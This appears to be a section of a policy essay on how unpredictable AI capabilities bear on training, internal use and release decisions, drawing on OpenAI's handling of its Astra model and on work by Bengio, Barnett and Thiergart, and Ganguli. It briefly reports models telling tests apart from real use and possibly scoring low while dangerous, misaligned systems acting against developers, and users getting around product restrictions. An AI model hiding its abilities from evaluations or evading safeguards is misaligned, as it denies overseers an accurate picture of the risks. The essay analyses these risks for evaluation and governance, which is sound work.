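The unpredictability claim matters most when a developer decides whether to train a model, because the developer can't test a model that doesn't exist and has to rely on forecasts. Forecasts have been much better for a model's loss than for abilities that smaller models lack. The claim matters less once training has begun, because the developer can test checkpoints and stop training.

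Forecasts have become more important as companies have started to worry about harm during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, rates models in a few areas of danger. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. To apply the Critical rule in time, OpenAI has to know, or at least suspect, before it finishes developing a model, that the model will reach that level.

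In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before, from several days of evaluations and from expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI then tightened its security controls and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, so some of that work must have taken place under weaker controls. No test before release could have undone that exposure, but an accurate forecast before training could have prompted the stricter controls earlier.

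Companies also use their models internally before releasing them, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. Internal use partly serves as a further test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to build new evaluations.

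Finding failures this way works well as long as they are minor. But in 2026, AI models caused harm before any public release. One was an unnamed OpenAI model that, according to Fortune (2026), played a key role in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold for longer.

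The difference between the decisions also depends on who might cause the harm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes misuse by people from harm by a misaligned system, one that acts against its developers' intentions. If the danger is misuse, even a sudden new ability need not be disastrous, because thorough tests could find it and the company could withhold the model, provided nobody steals it. A misaligned system could cause harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. An argument only about release therefore leaves out part of the danger, and the failure to forecast matters much more for that part.

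### Abilities found after release

Chain-of-thought prompting is a well-known example of an ability that people found in finished models. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers published the technique in 2022. It changes only the prompt, and CSET cites it as a simple method that can make models much better at mathematical tasks without further training.

LaMDA began to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting at about 10²³ FLOPs of training compute. The largest GPT-3 took about three times as much, so it was probably big enough to benefit when OpenAI released it, although the threshold varies between model families. A tester in 2020 who asked GPT-3 for direct answers to arithmetic problems would have underestimated its ability and could not have known this from the score. Even someone who had forecast those scores perfectly before training could still have been wrong about what users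 would get from the same model two years later.

Better arithmetic is hardly dangerous, but the example shows how a release decision can go out of date. Once someone publishes a better prompt, everyone with access to the model gains the ability at the same time, without any decision by the developer. The developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if it runs on the developer's own servers, but can't take back parameters it has published for download.

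Ganguli and colleagues report a similar discovery by players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. The game's developers had given the model extra training on fantasy stories, but players found inputs that made it discuss any subject they liked. GPT-3 already had this ability, and the players had found a way around a restriction that made the product look narrower than it was.

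### The addition example in the International AI Safety Report

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that "specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably" while overall performance improves steadily. Their example is adding large numbers, where performance jumped sharply once people prompted models to work step by step, in contrast to gradual improvement as models scaled. They add that researchers call such jumps "emergent capabilities", and that they make planning difficult because nobody can easily anticipate when AI systems will suddenly acquire important abilities.

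The passage combines the claims much as earlier writers did, and the example fits none of them well. The abruptness claim is about change within a narrow range of scale or training time, but a change of prompt happens at a fixed scale, after training has finished. Comparing two prompts on one model therefore can't show how quickly the ability arrives as models grow. The example also isn't evidence of emergence in the physicists' sense, because it doesn't show how the network does arithmetic.

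This example partly supports the unpredictability claim, because someone who extrapolated scores from direct prompting would have underestimated later results. But their main mistake would have been failing to predict that people would find a better way to prompt. The word "acquire" is misleading here, because the model didn't acquire anything between the two tests. The example is best understood as evidence about elicitation, meaning how well people can get a trained model to show an ability it already has.

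On a more charitable reading, Bengio and colleagues may have been summarizing a finding by Wei and colleagues, who counted chain-of-thought prompting as an emergent ability because it helped only models above a certain size. If so, they left out the comparison across sizes, which is the part that would have supported their point about scaling. They are more careful in the next few lines, where they say that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

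If abilities arrive unpredictably with scale, it makes sense for governments and companies to watch new training runs closely. If they arrive when someone finds a better prompt, developers also need to retest models they have already released. Elsewhere in their report, Bengio and colleagues mention another reason to retest. Models that reason step by step often do better with more computing time per question, so an old model may do more when its users can afford more computing time.

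### Whether testing before release is enough

Someone could accept that forecasts are poor and still reject the argument, on the grounds that a developer only needs to test the model before releasing it. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept this in principle for misuse, provided testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers might manage this if they, but not attackers, could use a version of the model without safety training or train it further on dangerous tasks. They would lose that advantage if the developer published the model's parameters or someone stole them.

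Barnett and Thiergart think that, in practice, current tests are extremely likely to miss important dangers. Their best evidence comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting security flaws. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of its buffer overflows, a type of memory error. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting tools, the model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and 100 per cent when it could try several times. A company that relied on the original test would have underestimated the model's single-attempt success rate about fourteenfold.

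A successful test proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong method. Even with a good method, repeated failures don't rule out a low success rate. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1 per cent of the time would still fail 300 times in a row in about 5 per cent of such tests, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The same model would succeed about 100 times in 10,000 similar attempts after release. More test attempts can reduce this uncertainty, but repeating one method doesn't show how much a better method could achieve.

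Bengio and colleagues report that models can now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a model could score low on a test and still have dangerous abilities. Tests also often overestimate how useful a model is in practice, because real work is messier than a benchmark. A high score on a dangerous task therefore does not prove that anyone could carry it out in the real world.

Even so, tests before release did find a dangerous ability in Astra. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical for hacking if it can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on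 1 September, confirmed that it did.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the material had been in the training data. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 severe flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

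OpenAI decided to release Astra with restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking features. Step 3 does not describe this case, because OpenAI had tested for this kind of ability before release and found it, even though AISI, which is outside the company, failed to forecast that Astra would break into its Zero Energy network.

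The company succeeded partly because of its rule for acting on uncertain evidence. If it had waited for proof that Astra was Critical, it would have started the stricter precautions up to 25 days later. Acting when it could not rule out the danger makes sense if tests show only the minimum a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did something similar in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

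OpenAI also knew what to look for. It first published its policy in December 2023, long before it had a model that came close to the Critical level for hacking. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of severe risk, and an ability outside them might have no test and no threshold. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model that has also learned from genetic data and can spot biological threats that human experts would miss. Astra's case is good evidence that a well-funded company can find a dangerous ability it has spent years preparing for, but much weaker evidence that it would find dangers nobody has listed. All of the evidence for the Critical rating also comes from OpenAI.

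### Warnings and the time between tests

Another reply is that gradual improvement gives developers a warning. If hacking ability grows steadily, earlier models will show a weaker form of it, and a company can prepare before the dangerous version arrives. The abruptness claim matters here because a true jump would remove the warning.

How much warning a developer gets also depends on how often it tests. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters to 80 per cent at 175 billion. On the smooth curve that fits those scores, versions with 26, 52 and 104 billion parameters would have scored about 27, 50 and 69 per cent. A company that tested at each of those sizes would have had warning of the ability. If it had trained only the 13 and 175 billion versions, it would have seen a low score followed by a high one, which is a jump for practical purposes even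 if the underlying curve is smooth.

The time between tests has the same effect as size. Suppose a company thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert an hour, and it tests its models every six months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, that length will grow by a factor of about 1.7 between tests, so the company should act once a model can complete 36-minute tasks. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, it should act at about 25 minutes. Mythos Preview could complete tasks about 30 times as long as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could less than eight months earlier. If growth that large could happen between two tests, the company would have to act at two minutes.

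None of these calculations involves a discontinuity. The company needs a safety margin as large as the growth it expects between tests, so a fast but smooth trend can be more dangerous than a small jump. The company must forecast that growth to choose the margin, so poor forecasting remains a problem even when tests are good.

According to Barnett and Thiergart, the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies explicitly relied on such a margin, and the assumptions behind it are unjustifiable. They say the margin could fail if the dangerous ability followed the warning sign so quickly that it arrived before the next test, or if a third factor, such as a new training method, produced both at once, leaving no warning. Researchers can explain why the warning comes first for induction heads, but they have no such explanation for most dangerous abilities.

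Developers also can't rely on testing only when they train a bigger model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that better algorithms can make a model more capable with the same compute, as can new techniques applied after training. OpenAI similarly said it wanted to test more often because advances in reasoning allow it to improve its models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. Chain-of-thought prompting is an extreme case because it involves no further training, so a company that scheduled its tests by training compute would not have scheduled one for it.

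Astra supports the idea that earlier models can give a warning. OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026, about seven months before it rated Astra as Critical, and says it strengthened its safeguards with each launch in between. OpenAI already had a policy in place, and seven months was long enough for it to improve its precautions, but not long enough to avoid pausing work when Astra arrived.

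Steinhardt argued in 2021 that new abilities take between six months and five years to go from barely present to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology. He gave the example of hacking abilities, which could make new kinds of misuse possible before anyone had time to react. His argument depends more on speed than Ganguli and colleagues' does, because a dangerous ability can do harm in his scenario even if everybody knows about it. But it doesn't require a sudden jump, since an ability that spreads steadily over three years would still be too fast for a legislature that takes five to pass a law.

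### Releasing a model known to be dangerous

A developer can also know about a danger and release the model anyway. This can happen even if all three claims are false, since the dangerous ability might have grown gradually, as forecast, in a system that isn't emergent.

Ganguli and colleagues expect developers to have strong motives to deploy large models despite potential harm. They list safety problems that companies knew about before deployment but could not reliably fix, including sexist or racist output and invented facts. Bengio and colleagues add that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and that many of the harms fall on people outside the company. They also report that there is no established way to check, before a release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

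Astra is a mild example, because OpenAI considered the danger and concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to allow a release. In its tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, the model refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's other protections, such as automatic filters and monitoring, would have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent. Whether this was good enough is a judgement about acceptable risk, and better knowledge of what Astra can do would not settle it. An internal group of safety leaders advises on such decisions, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final one.

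A knowing release doesn't refute the argument that a company might release a dangerous system unknowingly, because the same company could do both. But it does weaken any case for regulation that depends on emergent abilities. If all AI abilities proved to be gradual and predictable, developers would have a better chance of knowing the risks, but no new reason to act on what they knew.

The two problems also call for different remedies. Ganguli and colleagues recommend that companies pay people to attack their models before release, and that funders support tools that search automatically for unknown abilities. Both would help a developer that doesn't know what its model can do. The researchers also suggest oversight bodies that could publicly censure a company for ignoring their recommendations. Such bodies would be useful even when the company knew what its model could do.
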